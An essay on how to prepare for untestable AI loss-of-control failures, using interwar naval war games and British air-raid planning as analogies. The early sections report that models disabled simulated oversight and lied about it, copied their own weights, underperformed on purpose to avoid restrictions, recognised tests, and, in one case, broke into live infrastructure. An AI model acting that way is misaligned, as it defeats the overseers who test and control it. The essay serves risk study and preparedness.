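# Preparing for AI failures that have never been observed: lessons from military planning between the wars and in the Cold War

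## Why some AI failures cannot be tested for in advance

Companies that develop artificial intelligence test their models before release, and much of what they know about a model's dangers comes from those tests. Testing works well for failures that are common and do limited harm. For example, a developer can ask a chatbot ten thousand medical questions and count the wrong answers. Testing works badly for a small group of failures that would be catastrophic and that researchers have described in some detail but nobody has seen. Armed forces in peacetime have long had a similar difficulty, because they must prepare for wars, and for accidents with their own weapons, that they have never experienced. Their record since 1919 includes impressive successes and serious failures.

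An unobserved failure mode is a way a system could fail that someone has described but that has never happened in real use. People can prepare for it because it has been described. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself from its developer's computers onto rented cloud servers. They argue that, without knowing how likely this is, people can still ask who would detect it, which government agency would be responsible, and what legal powers would allow that agency to stop it.

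### Loss of control

A model loose on rented servers is one version of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Definitions differ on how permanent the loss must be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment for governments that drew on more than 100 experts, concentrates on cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a broader definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). It covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not specify whether they could regain it.

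*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) deals with the disagreement by grading outcomes. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be; the standard example is human extinction. These grades help in deciding which failures count as unobserved. In the summer of 2026, a system built on OpenAI's models was being tested for hacking ability when it broke into the live infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face (Tech Policy Press, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). Hugging Face contained the intrusion, which puts the event near the mild end of the scale. Bounded and strict loss of control remain hypothetical.

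According to Bengio and colleagues, the most severe failures would require three conditions at once. The system needs abilities that could defeat human control, it needs a tendency to use them that way, and people have to deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The tendency could come from a person's instructions, but the more common worry is misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. Experts disagree widely about whether the three conditions will ever coincide. Some think extinction is a plausible result, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Testing has not settled this disagreement, for three separate reasons.

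### Three obstacles to testing

The most obvious reason some AI failures cannot be tested for in advance is that a full test could cause the catastrophe it was meant to study. To fully test for loss of control, researchers would have to give a capable model real access and permissions and leave it free to escape. They therefore test parts of the event in artificial settings. In experiments that Bengio and colleagues review, models that had been given a goal and told to achieve it "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. In the same line of work, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers.

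*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that feature in accounts of loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of its authors independently rated each study on whether it measured the property in question, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. No study was rated high on the last criterion. The paper concludes that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence rather than a probability. The ratings rely heavily on judgement, as the paper acknowledges, but it explains the weak scores persuasively by suggesting that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous properties both realistically and responsibly.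 If so, strong evidence is scarce partly because researchers are cautious, and its scarcity should not reassure anyone.

With most technologies, use after release reveals problems that testing missed. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outside observers might detect loss of control, points out that AI governance also relies on learning from deployment, but that loss of control may not be reversible. People might therefore be unable to use what they learn from the first case.

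Another obstacle is that the failure may require abilities that current models lack. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet operate on their own for the long periods that loss of control would require. Agents lost track of their progress on long tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. A clean test result from such a model is uninformative, because the model could not have caused a loss of control whatever its tendencies were. These limits also do not last. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which more than triples it in a year. Uuk and colleagues, whose evidence stops with models from mid-2025, therefore describe their findings as a baseline for monitoring and warn policymakers against treating them as a ceiling on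 the risk. The severe scenarios also require a model to combine several abilities over long periods in real surroundings. The first model that can do this may be the first that can fail in this way, and tests of earlier models will have given little warning.

A model that has these abilities may not use them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes ability from propensity because an evaluator who shows that a system can complete a task learns little about when it would attempt that task outside the test. Developers therefore need evidence about behaviour as well as skill, but the last obstacle makes evidence about behaviour hard to obtain.

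An AI model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Bengio and colleagues reproduce passages of written reasoning in which o3, an OpenAI model, speculated during an evaluation that its task might be a test of alignment. They also describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of ability after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that models can often detect when they are being tested, and that this makes test results less trustworthy.

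Uuk and colleagues are more sceptical. They rate the evidence for situational awareness, the wider ability to know and use facts about one's own circumstances, as "weakly implausible", because a model that recognizes a public test may have seen the test's text in its training data. They were judging older models, however, and this is the only one of their eight ratings that changes direction when they score more generously. Even if a model only recognizes a test's wording, without understanding its situation, the results are misleading if it behaves better on material that looks like a test.

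### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Suppose that none of these obstacles existed, so that a developer could safely run the real event as often as it could afford to. Statistics would still limit what the developer could learn about a rare failure. Let *p* be the chance that a model fails in any one trial, and let *n* be the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

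(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Medical researchers, who often have to judge treatments that have not yet harmed anyone, call the shortcut the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic 1983 discussion of why observing zero events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

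*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact trial counts in the first three rows below. The last row follows from the same formula.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |
| 299 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| about 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 |

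A model that has completed 3,000 trials without failing could still fail 1,000 times in a million uses. A million uses is not many for leading AI systems, which 700 million or more people were using every week in February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues.

The bound is only an upper limit on the failure rate, which may well be zero. But a clean run does little to distinguish a safe model from one that fails rarely. A model that failed once in 10,000 uses would pass all 3,000 trials about 74% of the time, and would then fail about 100 times in the next million uses. That may be acceptable for wrong answers to trivia questions, but even one irreversible failure is too many. Keeping the chance of any failure in a million uses below 1% requires a failure rate below about 1 in 100 million, and demonstrating that at 95% confidence would take roughly 300 million clean trials.

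*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states the same difficulty as a theorem about red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model on purpose to find its faults. For a fixed rule about what counts as harm and a maximum number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. A stricter rule that counts borderline answers as harmful raises the measured rate, and may raise it enough for the trials to be informative. But the evaluator is then counting near misses in place of the harm itself, and has to argue that the near misses are a guide to it.

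All of this assumes, as *R-BED* states, that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the system will operate. Both assumptions can easily fail. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios, each reworded 100 times. If the rewordings of a scenario all pass or fail together, the developer has in effect run only 30 trials, and the bound is close to 1 in 10. Or suppose the trials are independent but cover only 99% of the situations that arise in use. The system could fail every time in the remaining 1%, so the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90, or 11,000 failures in a million uses. The missing situations are also unlikely to be harmless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists, among the things that benchmarks may leave out, the tools, users, permissions and combinations of components that determine how a system behaves elsewhere. A system would need these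 to do serious damage.

Better statistics help only up to a point. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on the combined probability of every type of failure that testing has not yet found. Its simulations drew 3,000 sessions from a collection of 4,961 and repeated this 1,000 times. The researchers had the whole collection, so they could compute the true probability of the unseen failures and compare it with their bound. A developer about to release a model cannot check the bound this way, because it has no such collection of the model's future uses.

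Evaluation awareness makes test results a worse guide to behaviour in use than any gap in coverage does. If a model behaves in one fixed way whenever it infers that it is being tested, evaluators see only that behaviour, and three million trials would be no better than 3,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* concludes from information theory that combining more sources of evidence cannot reveal more about the model than that behaviour does.

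### Preparing without the event

An organization can prepare for a failure it cannot test for, but it has to do so without a reliable estimate of how likely the failure is. Governments find this awkward. Mengesha and colleagues note that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years ahead or have an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 years. Armed forces have seldom been able to leave such risks out, and four terms from their practice recur throughout the subject.

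Doctrine is an organization's agreed account of how it will act in a given kind of situation, which it teaches and practises before the situation arises. For an AI developer it might settle who may shut down a misbehaving model, and on what evidence. A proxy is a test, measurement or model that stands in for an event nobody can observe directly; the experiments with simulated oversight are proxies. An exercise is a rehearsal with real people and real equipment under invented conditions. In a war game, players make decisions against an opponent on a map or table while umpires rule on the results. (Governments and companies also hold tabletop exercises, in which officials or staff talk through their response to an unfolding scenario.)

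The historian Michael Howard compared the peacetime officer to a surgeon who must stop operating on real people, spend twenty or thirty years reading books and practising on rubber dummies, and then return to operating. Nobody would be surprised if the results were poor. This version of the comparison comes from a footnote in Murray (2002), *Two Lectures*, on military innovation between the world wars. Murray dates Howard's essay to 1973, but Kitchen and Mitchell (2022), in *Michael Howard and the Historian's Craft*, date its publication to February 1962.

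Military planners face versions of all three obstacles to testing AI. They cannot start a war to find out whether a plan works. The next war may involve weapons that did not exist when they wrote the plan. And a real enemy may not behave like the colleague who played the enemy in an exercise. Murray argues that military institutions have to develop doctrine for conditions they can rarely reproduce in peacetime, while the daily business of running the organization distracts their leaders from the task. The parallel with AI is imperfect, partly because most armies had earlier wars to study, but it is close enough to make their methods worth examining.

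Murray also thinks that even farsighted planners always get some things wrong, but they can aim to be less wrong than their opponents and to adapt faster. The same is true of planning for civil emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues recall that an influenza pandemic headed the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Yet the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, which turned out to be the defining feature of COVID-19. Naming a danger correctly is therefore a poor measure of how well an organization has prepared.

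Hindsight makes it hard to judge such efforts fairly. Murray warns that historians who work backwards from a famous victory or defeat easily find the decisions that led to it, but tend to leave out the arguments, accidents and uncertainty that surrounded those decisions. It is safer to start from what people knew at the time, including what they feared and what evidence they had for it. The next questions are which proxies and exercises took the place of the real event, how closely these resembled it, who saw the results, and whether anyone who saw a bad one could change the plan, delay the weapon or spend the money. A realistic exercise achieves little if the officers who learn from it have no authority over what happens next. It makes sense to ask what happened in the end only after answering these questions. A war sometimes tested the preparations within a few years, but where the feared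 event never came, it is hard to tell whether the preparation was good or the planners were lucky.

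## The US Navy learns to use aircraft carriers before it has them, 1919–1941

After the First World War, US naval planners thought their next major war would probably be against Japan. The fleet would have to cross the Pacific, pass through island chains that Japan controlled, and fight close to Japanese bases. Both sides would have aircraft, but nobody knew what aircraft could do in a large sea battle. No navy had ever fought one with carriers, and in 1919 the US Navy did not own a carrier. Its first, the *Langley*, was a slow converted coal ship, and no aeroplane landed on it at sea until October 1922. The first two carriers fit to accompany the fleet, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, entered service late in 1927. By then, as Murray points out, American officers had worked out a carrier doctrine.

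Navy officers learned to use carriers through war games at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, and through annual exercises at sea called Fleet Problems. Unlike the games, the exercises needed at least some real ships, but they also involved real weather, fuel shortages and pilots. Officers used the results of each to correct the other.

### The games at Newport

Admiral William Sims became president of the College in 1919. He had helped bring about the all-big-gun battleship and, as MacDonald recounts in *Flattops in the War Games*, did not immediately support naval aviation. Bombing tests against ships in 1921 helped change his mind. By March 1922 he had written that "the battleship is dead," according to *Carrier Evolution V*.

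Sims added aircraft to the games without waiting for those tests. *Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2017), a history based on all the surviving games of the College's senior course, reports that he ordered new aircraft rules almost as soon as he arrived. In a tactical game, students moved model ships across a marked floor, and each turn represented a few minutes. One team was Blue, the United States, and the other was usually Orange, Japan. Umpires used the rules to decide what each side could see, how many weapons hit, and how much damage they did. The 1923 rules included the following.

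| Question | Rule in 1923 |
|---|---|
| How quickly can aircraft take off? | A fighter every 15 seconds, a torpedo bomber every minute |
| How quickly can a lift bring up more aircraft? | Two fighters or one torpedo bomber every two minutes |
| How quickly can aircraft land? | One every two minutes by day, every four at night |
| How often does a landing wreck the aircraft? | 5% of the time by day, 10% at night |
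| How often does an aircraft fail to return at all? | 4% of the time |
| What sinks a large carrier? | The equivalent of twelve hits from 14-inch guns |
| What destroys its flight deck? | Two 100-pound bombs, or ten 25-pound bombs |

Friedman calls the early carrier rules guesswork, but players who took them seriously ran into problems that were not obvious from any single rule, such as the order in which a carrier should launch its aircraft. In 1923 a large carrier in the game had 24 aircraft on deck (18 fighters and 6 torpedo bombers) and 48 in the hangar below (18 fighters and 30 torpedo bombers). The 24 on deck could take off in ten and a half minutes. Bringing up the other 48 on a single lift would take 78 minutes, and during that time two small bombs could put the ship out of action. A commander who launched aircraft in small groups therefore risked losing the deck before most of them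 had left it. It was better to crowd as many as possible onto the deck, start their engines together and launch them in one mass. By 1925 the Navy thought of carrier attacks in terms of this "deck-load" strike.

The rules also implied that squadrons would lose aircraft quickly. An aeroplane with a 4% chance of not returning and a 5% chance of being wrecked on landing survives a flight about 91% of the time. After ten flights each, a squadron of 18 would be down to about 7 even without combat, which made the losses much worse. Friedman credits the games with persuading the Navy to set up programmes that could train enough pilots for a long war, which Japan did not do.

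Players also learned by watching their opponents. In a game played in January and February 1924, Blue had to escort a supply convoy from Guam to the Philippines. Blue kept its carrier at the centre of the formation for protection, but the ship had to steam away at high speed whenever it launched aircraft. Orange sent its carrier well away from the rest of its fleet after launching, and Blue's scouts found the other Orange ships but missed the carrier. In 1929, a carrier detached from its fleet produced the most famous result of the exercises at sea.

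### From Newport to the *Langley*

Captain Joseph Reeves studied at the College in 1923–24 and then taught tactics there. In 1925 he took command of the main fleet's aircraft squadrons and made the *Langley* his flagship. It originally carried eight aircraft. Reeves knew from the games that a carrier's value depended heavily on how many aircraft it could put into the air at once, and he could now test that number on the *Langley*.

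The main delay was in landing. If the crew took each aircraft below by lift before the next one came in, the others had to circle and burn fuel. Reeves had the crew push each arriving aircraft forward and park it on deck, so that the next could land behind it. With aircraft parked on deck, the hangar no longer limited how many the ship could carry, and by 1928 the *Langley* was operating about forty. Some experienced aviators thought the new methods dangerous, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, and Reeves had qualified only as an observer, not as a pilot. But his crews kept a good safety record, and every later American carrier used his methods. At the Battle of Midway in June 1942, three American carriers operated as many aircraft as four Japanese ones.

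The College revised its game rules using experience from the *Langley*. By 1925 players had to allow four minutes to prepare a fighter after it reached the deck and five for a torpedo bomber, and from 1926 the rules used the performance of real American aircraft. The College also reduced its estimates of how often bombs would hit, because trials showed how hard it was to strike a turning ship. In 1927 students at Newport played the scenario of Fleet Problem VII on the game floor while the fleet carried it out in the Caribbean, and officers compared the two afterwards. Some of the rules still rested on opinion. Rear Admiral Ernest King, then in charge of naval aircraft, noted in 1935 that aircraft were the only naval weapon that war had not yet really tested.

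The games also influenced ship design. Players kept losing the use of their carriers when flight decks were damaged, and under the early rules a carrier with a wrecked deck was out for the whole campaign. When the Navy planned a new carrier in 1930, the College's arguments helped defeat a proposal for a small one that would stay with the battleships. The resulting ship, the *Yorktown*, had a light wooden deck that its own crew could repair, equipment for landing aircraft at either end, and a catapult that could launch them from the hangar if the deck was unusable.

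Friedman contrasts these ships with Japan's two best carriers, the *Shōkaku* and *Zuikaku*, which missed Midway after the Battle of the Coral Sea a month earlier. Only the *Shōkaku* had a wrecked deck, though Friedman attributes both absences to battle damage. The *Zuikaku* was unharmed but had lost too many of its aircrew, so its absence is better evidence of the other danger the games revealed, the loss of pilots.

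The largest change, a new war plan, came from a game about strategy. For years the Navy had planned to send the fleet straight to the Philippines, a plan officers nicknamed the "through ticket." Each year's course ended with a month-long "Big Game," usually based on the war plan. The 1933 game indicated that the fleet would fail if it did not seize bases along the way. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Friedman writes that the evaluator's comments on this game led the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, to revise the plan. The new plan, to advance from island to island, resembles what the Navy did in 1943–45. It also meant accepting that the Philippines and their American garrison would fall first, and Friedman doubts that the planners could have won that argument without the game.

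The people who ran the games had access to the people who made decisions, which helped. Until 1934 the College was part of the Chief of Naval Operations' own office. Admiral William Pratt, the Chief for most of 1930–34, had been the College's president, and the division that wrote the war plans accepted only officers who had played the games. After Pratt retired, however, the Navy moved the College into its school system and stopped asking its opinion on new warships. The building programme of 1939–40 favoured battleships over carriers. Friedman argues that the Navy had already made the important decisions, and that by the time of the war all but one of its admirals had attended the College. His claim that gaming was a key to victory in the Pacific is probably somewhat too strong, since Japan built a powerful carrier force without a comparable system. His argument is more persuasive on pilots,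 repairable decks and island bases, where Japan did worse.

### The Fleet Problems

The Navy held 21 Fleet Problems between 1923 and 1940. In each one, two forces competed with no scripted outcome, and their commanders received an objective and made their own plans. According to CIMSEC, a forum on maritime security, the organizers often gave the Blue side too few ships and a good chance of losing.

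The early exercises relied heavily on simulation. In the first, in 1923, battleships stood in for carriers, and one aeroplane representing a squadron of 15 dropped miniature bombs and "destroyed" a spillway on the Panama Canal. In an exercise the following year, almost 70% of one side's force was imaginary. A vice admiral complained, and no later Fleet Problem relied so heavily on imaginary ships. Umpires decided who had hit whom. The Tides of History's *Book Review To Train the Fleet for War by Albert Nofi* (2020) describes crews simulating gunfire with fireworks and searchlights, and notes that torpedo damage was especially hard to judge until the Navy had dummy torpedoes.

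Free play sometimes produced very little. In the 1925 exercise, the two main fleets never found each other. Admiral Robert Coontz, who commanded the US Fleet, called the exercise "most interesting" because it had shown that fleets could pass each other without noticing. The organizers started the fleets closer together for the next two exercises.

Each Fleet Problem ended with a critique that usually lasted several days and could involve hundreds of officers. They argued over what had happened and drew up recommendations for the Navy. After each of two carrier raids, officers drew very different conclusions from the same result.

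### The Panama Canal, January 1929

Fleet Problem IX was the first exercise for the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. Pratt commanded the Black force, which had to disable the Panama Canal, and Vice Admiral Montgomery Taylor commanded the Blue force, which defended it. Time's *Canal Destroyed* reported 99 Black ships and 75 Blue ones. Each side had one carrier, and Blue also had land-based aircraft.

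Pratt first planned to send the *Saratoga* on a long detour towards the Galápagos Islands, together with battleships and destroyers, to reach the canal from an unexpected direction, but the Navy's budget did not provide enough fuel for all the destroyers to go that way. Reeves, now a rear admiral, suggested sending the *Saratoga* at high speed with only one cruiser, the *Omaha*, and Pratt agreed. The admiral aboard the *Omaha* outranked Reeves but let him command because the mission was mainly an air attack. Partly because of the fuel shortage, the Navy had its first test of a carrier force operating apart from the battle fleet.

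Taylor had guessed that an air attack was coming, and spread out his cruisers and most of his destroyers to detect it two days in advance. On 25 January his own carrier, the *Lexington*, acting on a mistaken report of where Black's battleships were, began launching aircraft when the battleships were only 15 miles away, hidden by a squall. They came into view and opened fire. The umpires should have ruled her sunk, but to keep her in the exercise they declared her heavily damaged and limited her speed to 18 knots.

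Meanwhile a Blue destroyer sighted the *Saratoga* and reported her position before being "sunk." The cruiser *Detroit* came to investigate, and the *Saratoga* "sank" her too. The *Omaha* was now low on fuel, so the *Detroit* was ordered to change sides and escort the *Saratoga*. The *Detroit* broke the rules by continuing to send information to Blue, though cheating was surprisingly rare, according to *The Tides of History*. Taylor sent the *Lexington* after the *Saratoga*, but at 18 knots the *Lexington* could not get close enough to find her.

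At 5:48 the next morning, 140 miles from the canal, the *Saratoga* began launching 70 aircraft. They reached two sets of locks at about seven o'clock and met only a few Army fighters, which the Navy's fighters drove off. The umpires ruled that the locks were destroyed and the canal unusable. Black lost no aircraft to the enemy, although several ran low on fuel and had to land and "surrender." Soon afterwards Blue battleships found the *Saratoga* in fog and "sank" it, and then a submarine "sank" it again, but the umpires let it continue both times.

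Admiral Henry Wiley, the commander of the US Fleet, devoted half of his report to aviation and worried about the risks that both carriers had run. Pratt thought that disabling the canal was worth losing a carrier. The exercise showed that a carrier could travel a long way with almost no escort and launch 70 aircraft before dawn, and that it was in great danger once surface ships came within range. A single raid could not show how often such raids would succeed. Nor could it settle whether the canal was worth a carrier, because that depended on the value of each in a war that had not started.

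Pratt and Reeves had the most to gain from results that favoured aircraft, but they reported unfavourable ones too. In the 1931 Fleet Problem, carriers failed to stop an invasion fleet. Pratt reported that most officers found air attack less useful for defence than they had expected, according to the Press Association's *Naval Warfare*, and Reeves said that aircraft alone could not stop battleships from advancing.

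### Pearl Harbor, February 1932

A joint exercise with the Army in 1932 tested the defences of Oahu, the Hawaiian island where Pearl Harbor lies. The attacking force, Blue, had to recapture the island from Black, which had 20,000 men, 17 submarines, six small mine vessels and 45 aircraft, according to Time's *Grand Joint Exercise No. 4*. Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell led the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* ahead of the invasion fleet.

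His report, the U.S. Navy's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932), describes the attack in detail. Before dawn on Sunday 7 February, the carriers were about forty miles off the island's northern tip when they launched 150 aircraft into rain and a 35-knot wind. The pilots attacked two airfields, an Army barracks and scattered groups of parked aircraft. They met slight opposition, and every aeroplane returned. However, several squadrons attacked dummy aircraft on Ford Island, in the middle of Pearl Harbor, and 15 bombers attacked an ammunition store that the defenders had emptied. While the *Saratoga* was preparing to recover her aircraft, a submarine fired two torpedoes at her from 2,500 yards, and an umpire assessed 19% damage.

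Yarnell listed no ships among his targets, and his own table shows 26 aircraft lost to enemy action in the first raid. American Heritage's *Early Warning* (2026) portrays him as a prophet whom battleship admirals ignored. It says that his bombers struck ships in the harbour and that the umpires later ruled that anti-aircraft guns had hit 45 of his aircraft.

The umpires were hard on Yarnell in the days that followed. He had 56 fighters available before a third raid on 10 February. Umpires counted 16 lost that morning and ruled that a bomb had put the *Saratoga*'s flight deck permanently out of use. By the evening the Chief Umpire had decided that Blue had three fighters left. These three had to protect the landings two days later, when Black's aircraft strafed the beaches. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that the Army's commander concluded that an invasion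 needed control of the air. That was sound advice, but the umpires' rulings had partly caused the fighter shortage that prompted it.

Yarnell objected to the umpires' rulings. He wrote that an exercise demonstrates time, movement, equipment and the endurance of crews, but not damage, which umpires have to estimate quickly from incomplete information, using rules that can mislead. He made his own estimates from the record of the First World War and from weapons tests, and concluded that his raids would have won complete control of the air. His estimates were also opinions, and it was his own force that was being judged.

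The umpires doubted that carriers could attack Oahu against a strong air defence without serious losses. Yarnell's practical advice was closer to the umpires' view than *Early Warning* suggests. He wrote that an enemy would most likely take over airfields on the outlying islands and keep its carriers out of range, because no country was likely to have enough carriers to risk them against shore defences. On Sunday 7 December 1941, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers. The 1932 exercise had shown that a raid could achieve surprise, but it gave no evidence about whether an enemy would think the risk worth taking. Yarnell, who had led the raid in the exercise, guessed wrong about that.

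### What a game can show

The lasting lessons from Newport were mostly problems, such as what to do when a flight deck is wrecked, where to find replacement pilots, and how a fleet can fight 5,000 miles from a dockyard. An opponent who is trying to win will find weaknesses that a planner working alone overlooks. Engineers and commanders can then study those weaknesses by other means, as Reeves did on the *Langley*.

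Games are much worse at estimating the odds, because whoever writes the rules chooses them. Suppose 18 aircraft each drop one 100-pound bomb on a carrier, and two hits will wreck the deck, as in 1923. The attack succeeds about 90% of the time if the rules give each bomb a 20% chance of hitting, but only about 23% of the time if they give it a 5% chance. Playing the game a hundred times would accurately measure the consequences of the chosen figure but would give no evidence that the figure was right. The advice to build repairable decks depended less on this figure, because a navy would want them even if only one attack in four succeeded.

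Mistaken rules can also hide a problem. Under the College's rules, a single bomb could not sink a carrier. At Midway, one bomb destroyed the Japanese carrier *Akagi* because it set off fires among armed and fuelled aircraft.

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war, studied at the Naval War College in Newport in 1922–23. While they were there, his classmate Roscoe MacFall devised the circular formation that later protected American carriers, and Nimitz afterwards persuaded the fleet to adopt it. In a 1960 lecture at the College, Nimitz said that officers had re-enacted the war with Japan so often in the games there that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise," except for the kamikaze attacks near the end.

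This is a fair description of the campaign as a whole. Players had foreseen that the fleet would fight a series of battles against aircraft and submarines on the way across the Pacific, and that it would need island bases and long-range scouts. But Friedman identifies important omissions. The games had no large submarine campaign against Japanese merchant shipping, though such a campaign became one of the most effective parts of the real war. Nobody imagined how fast the Navy would learn to build airfields. Players did not consider that, after an attack, the American public might refuse to make peace while the country built a new fleet, or that Japan might refuse to surrender when it had plainly lost.

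Night fighting is the hardest test of Nimitz's claim. Before dawn on 9 August 1942, Japanese cruisers surprised an Allied force near Savo Island, off Guadalcanal, and sank three American heavy cruisers and one Australian without losing a ship in the battle. More than a thousand Allied sailors died. Friedman found that war-game players on the Japanese side had repeatedly chosen risky night torpedo attacks simply because their situation called for them, although historians often cite Savo as something the Americans had not expected.

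The Navy had therefore anticipated the tactic in its games, but not how good Japan would be at it. Japanese crews had trained intensively for night battle, and their Type 93 torpedo, which burned its fuel in pure oxygen, could travel about 20 kilometres at nearly 50 knots. The standard American destroyer torpedo covered less than 6 kilometres at a similar speed, and American torpedoes also had serious faults. At Savo the Type 93's range mattered less than surprise and poor Allied readiness, but the torpedo did great damage in later night battles. In its games the College normally gave foreign aircraft the same performance as American ones unless there was no American equivalent. That is reasonable when intelligence is poor, but a game built on such assumptions cannot show players that the enemy's weapon is better. Murray adds that overconfidence led both American services to underestimate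 their likely opponents.

### The Japanese games before Midway

Japan's navy also used war games, and one of them is a standard example of how to misuse the method. In early May 1942 senior officers met aboard the battleship *Yamato* to rehearse the attack on Midway, an American-held atoll northwest of Hawaii. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, chief of staff of the Combined Fleet, presided. In the game, American bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers. An umpire, Masatake Okumiya, threw dice and ruled that the bombers had scored nine hits and sunk the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki reportedly cut the hits to three, which sank only the *Kaga*, and later allowed that ship to return for the next stage of the game. In the real battle a month later, American aircraft sank both ships and the other two carriers in the force.

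The story comes from a postwar book by Okumiya and Mitsuo Fuchida, a naval aviator. The book needs careful handling, because Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully showed in their 2005 history *Shattered Sword* that important parts of Fuchida's account of the battle itself are wrong. Peter Perla, a historian and designer of war games, has defended Ugaki's ruling on its merits. A chief umpire may overrule a very unlikely roll of the dice, and in the real battle the aircraft based on Midway did not hit any Japanese carriers. Dive-bombers from the American carriers did the damage. For Midway's own aircraft, Ugaki's three hits were closer to the real result than Okumiya's nine.

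The American umpires of 1929 had done much the same when they kept the *Lexington* afloat, and for a similar reason, since everyone had assembled to practise the rest of the operation. The more serious complaint about the Japanese games is about how the officers handled a problem the games raised. Somebody reportedly asked what the carrier force would do if American carriers appeared while its own aircraft were away attacking Midway, and got a vague answer. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the fleet's commander, did tell the carrier force to hold half its aircraft ready to attack ships. On the morning of the battle, the carrier force's commander, Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, was rearming those aircraft for a second strike on Midway when a scout reported American ships.

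Letting the *Akagi* stay sunk in the war game probably would not have changed much. Yamamoto had already forced the plan past a reluctant naval staff in Tokyo in April, and he was unlikely to abandon it because of a dice roll. The Japanese players also could not have known that American codebreakers were reading enough of their signals to work out the target and approximate date, or that three American carriers would therefore be waiting northeast of Midway before the attack began.

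## Britain prepares for mass air attack, 1934–1940

British planners feared losing a war in its first few weeks. They expected an enemy air force to bomb London so heavily that the government would have to surrender before the army or navy could affect the result. People sometimes called this the "knock-out blow" (Airminded, *Facing Armageddon*, 2008).

The evidence came mainly from the First World War, when German air raids killed 1,413 people in Britain. The worst raid, by 20 bombers on 13 June 1917, killed 162 people in London and injured 432, according to History of Government's *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015). It caused about an eighth of all the casualties from these raids.

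*The Expected Attack* (Titmuss, 1950), a chapter of the official history of Britain's wartime social services, describes how the Air Staff, the planners of the Royal Air Force (RAF), used these raids to forecast casualties. Across the country, each ton of bombs had killed or injured about 16 people. In London the figure was 52 for sixteen night raids and 121 for two day raids. In 1924 the Air Staff settled on 50 casualties per ton for crowded cities, a third of them fatal.

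Officials then multiplied this figure by the expected weight of bombs, which kept rising. In 1924 they forecast 100 tons for the first day of an attack on London. In 1934 the Air Staff expected up to 150 tons a day, and in 1937 it expected 644. To reach 644, it assumed that 1,710 German bombers could carry 2,250 tons a day, subtracted a third for raids on France, and made further deductions for weather, breakdowns and British defences. Every step was a guess about an air force that Germany was still building, though the result looked precise.

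Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister and former prime minister, told the House of Commons in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Many RAF leaders agreed and thought Britain's best protection was its own bomber force. Defending fighters could seldom find the attackers in time.

### Finding the bombers

Britain already had part of a defence. In 1917–18 Major-General Edward Ashmore had organized observers around London who telephoned their sightings to a central room, where staff moved counters across a large map. Jordan, a historian of air power, argues that the RAF went on developing air defence throughout the years between the wars. But it lacked early warning. Concrete mirrors that focused the sound of engines often detected aircraft only about five miles away, which a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour would cover in 90 seconds.

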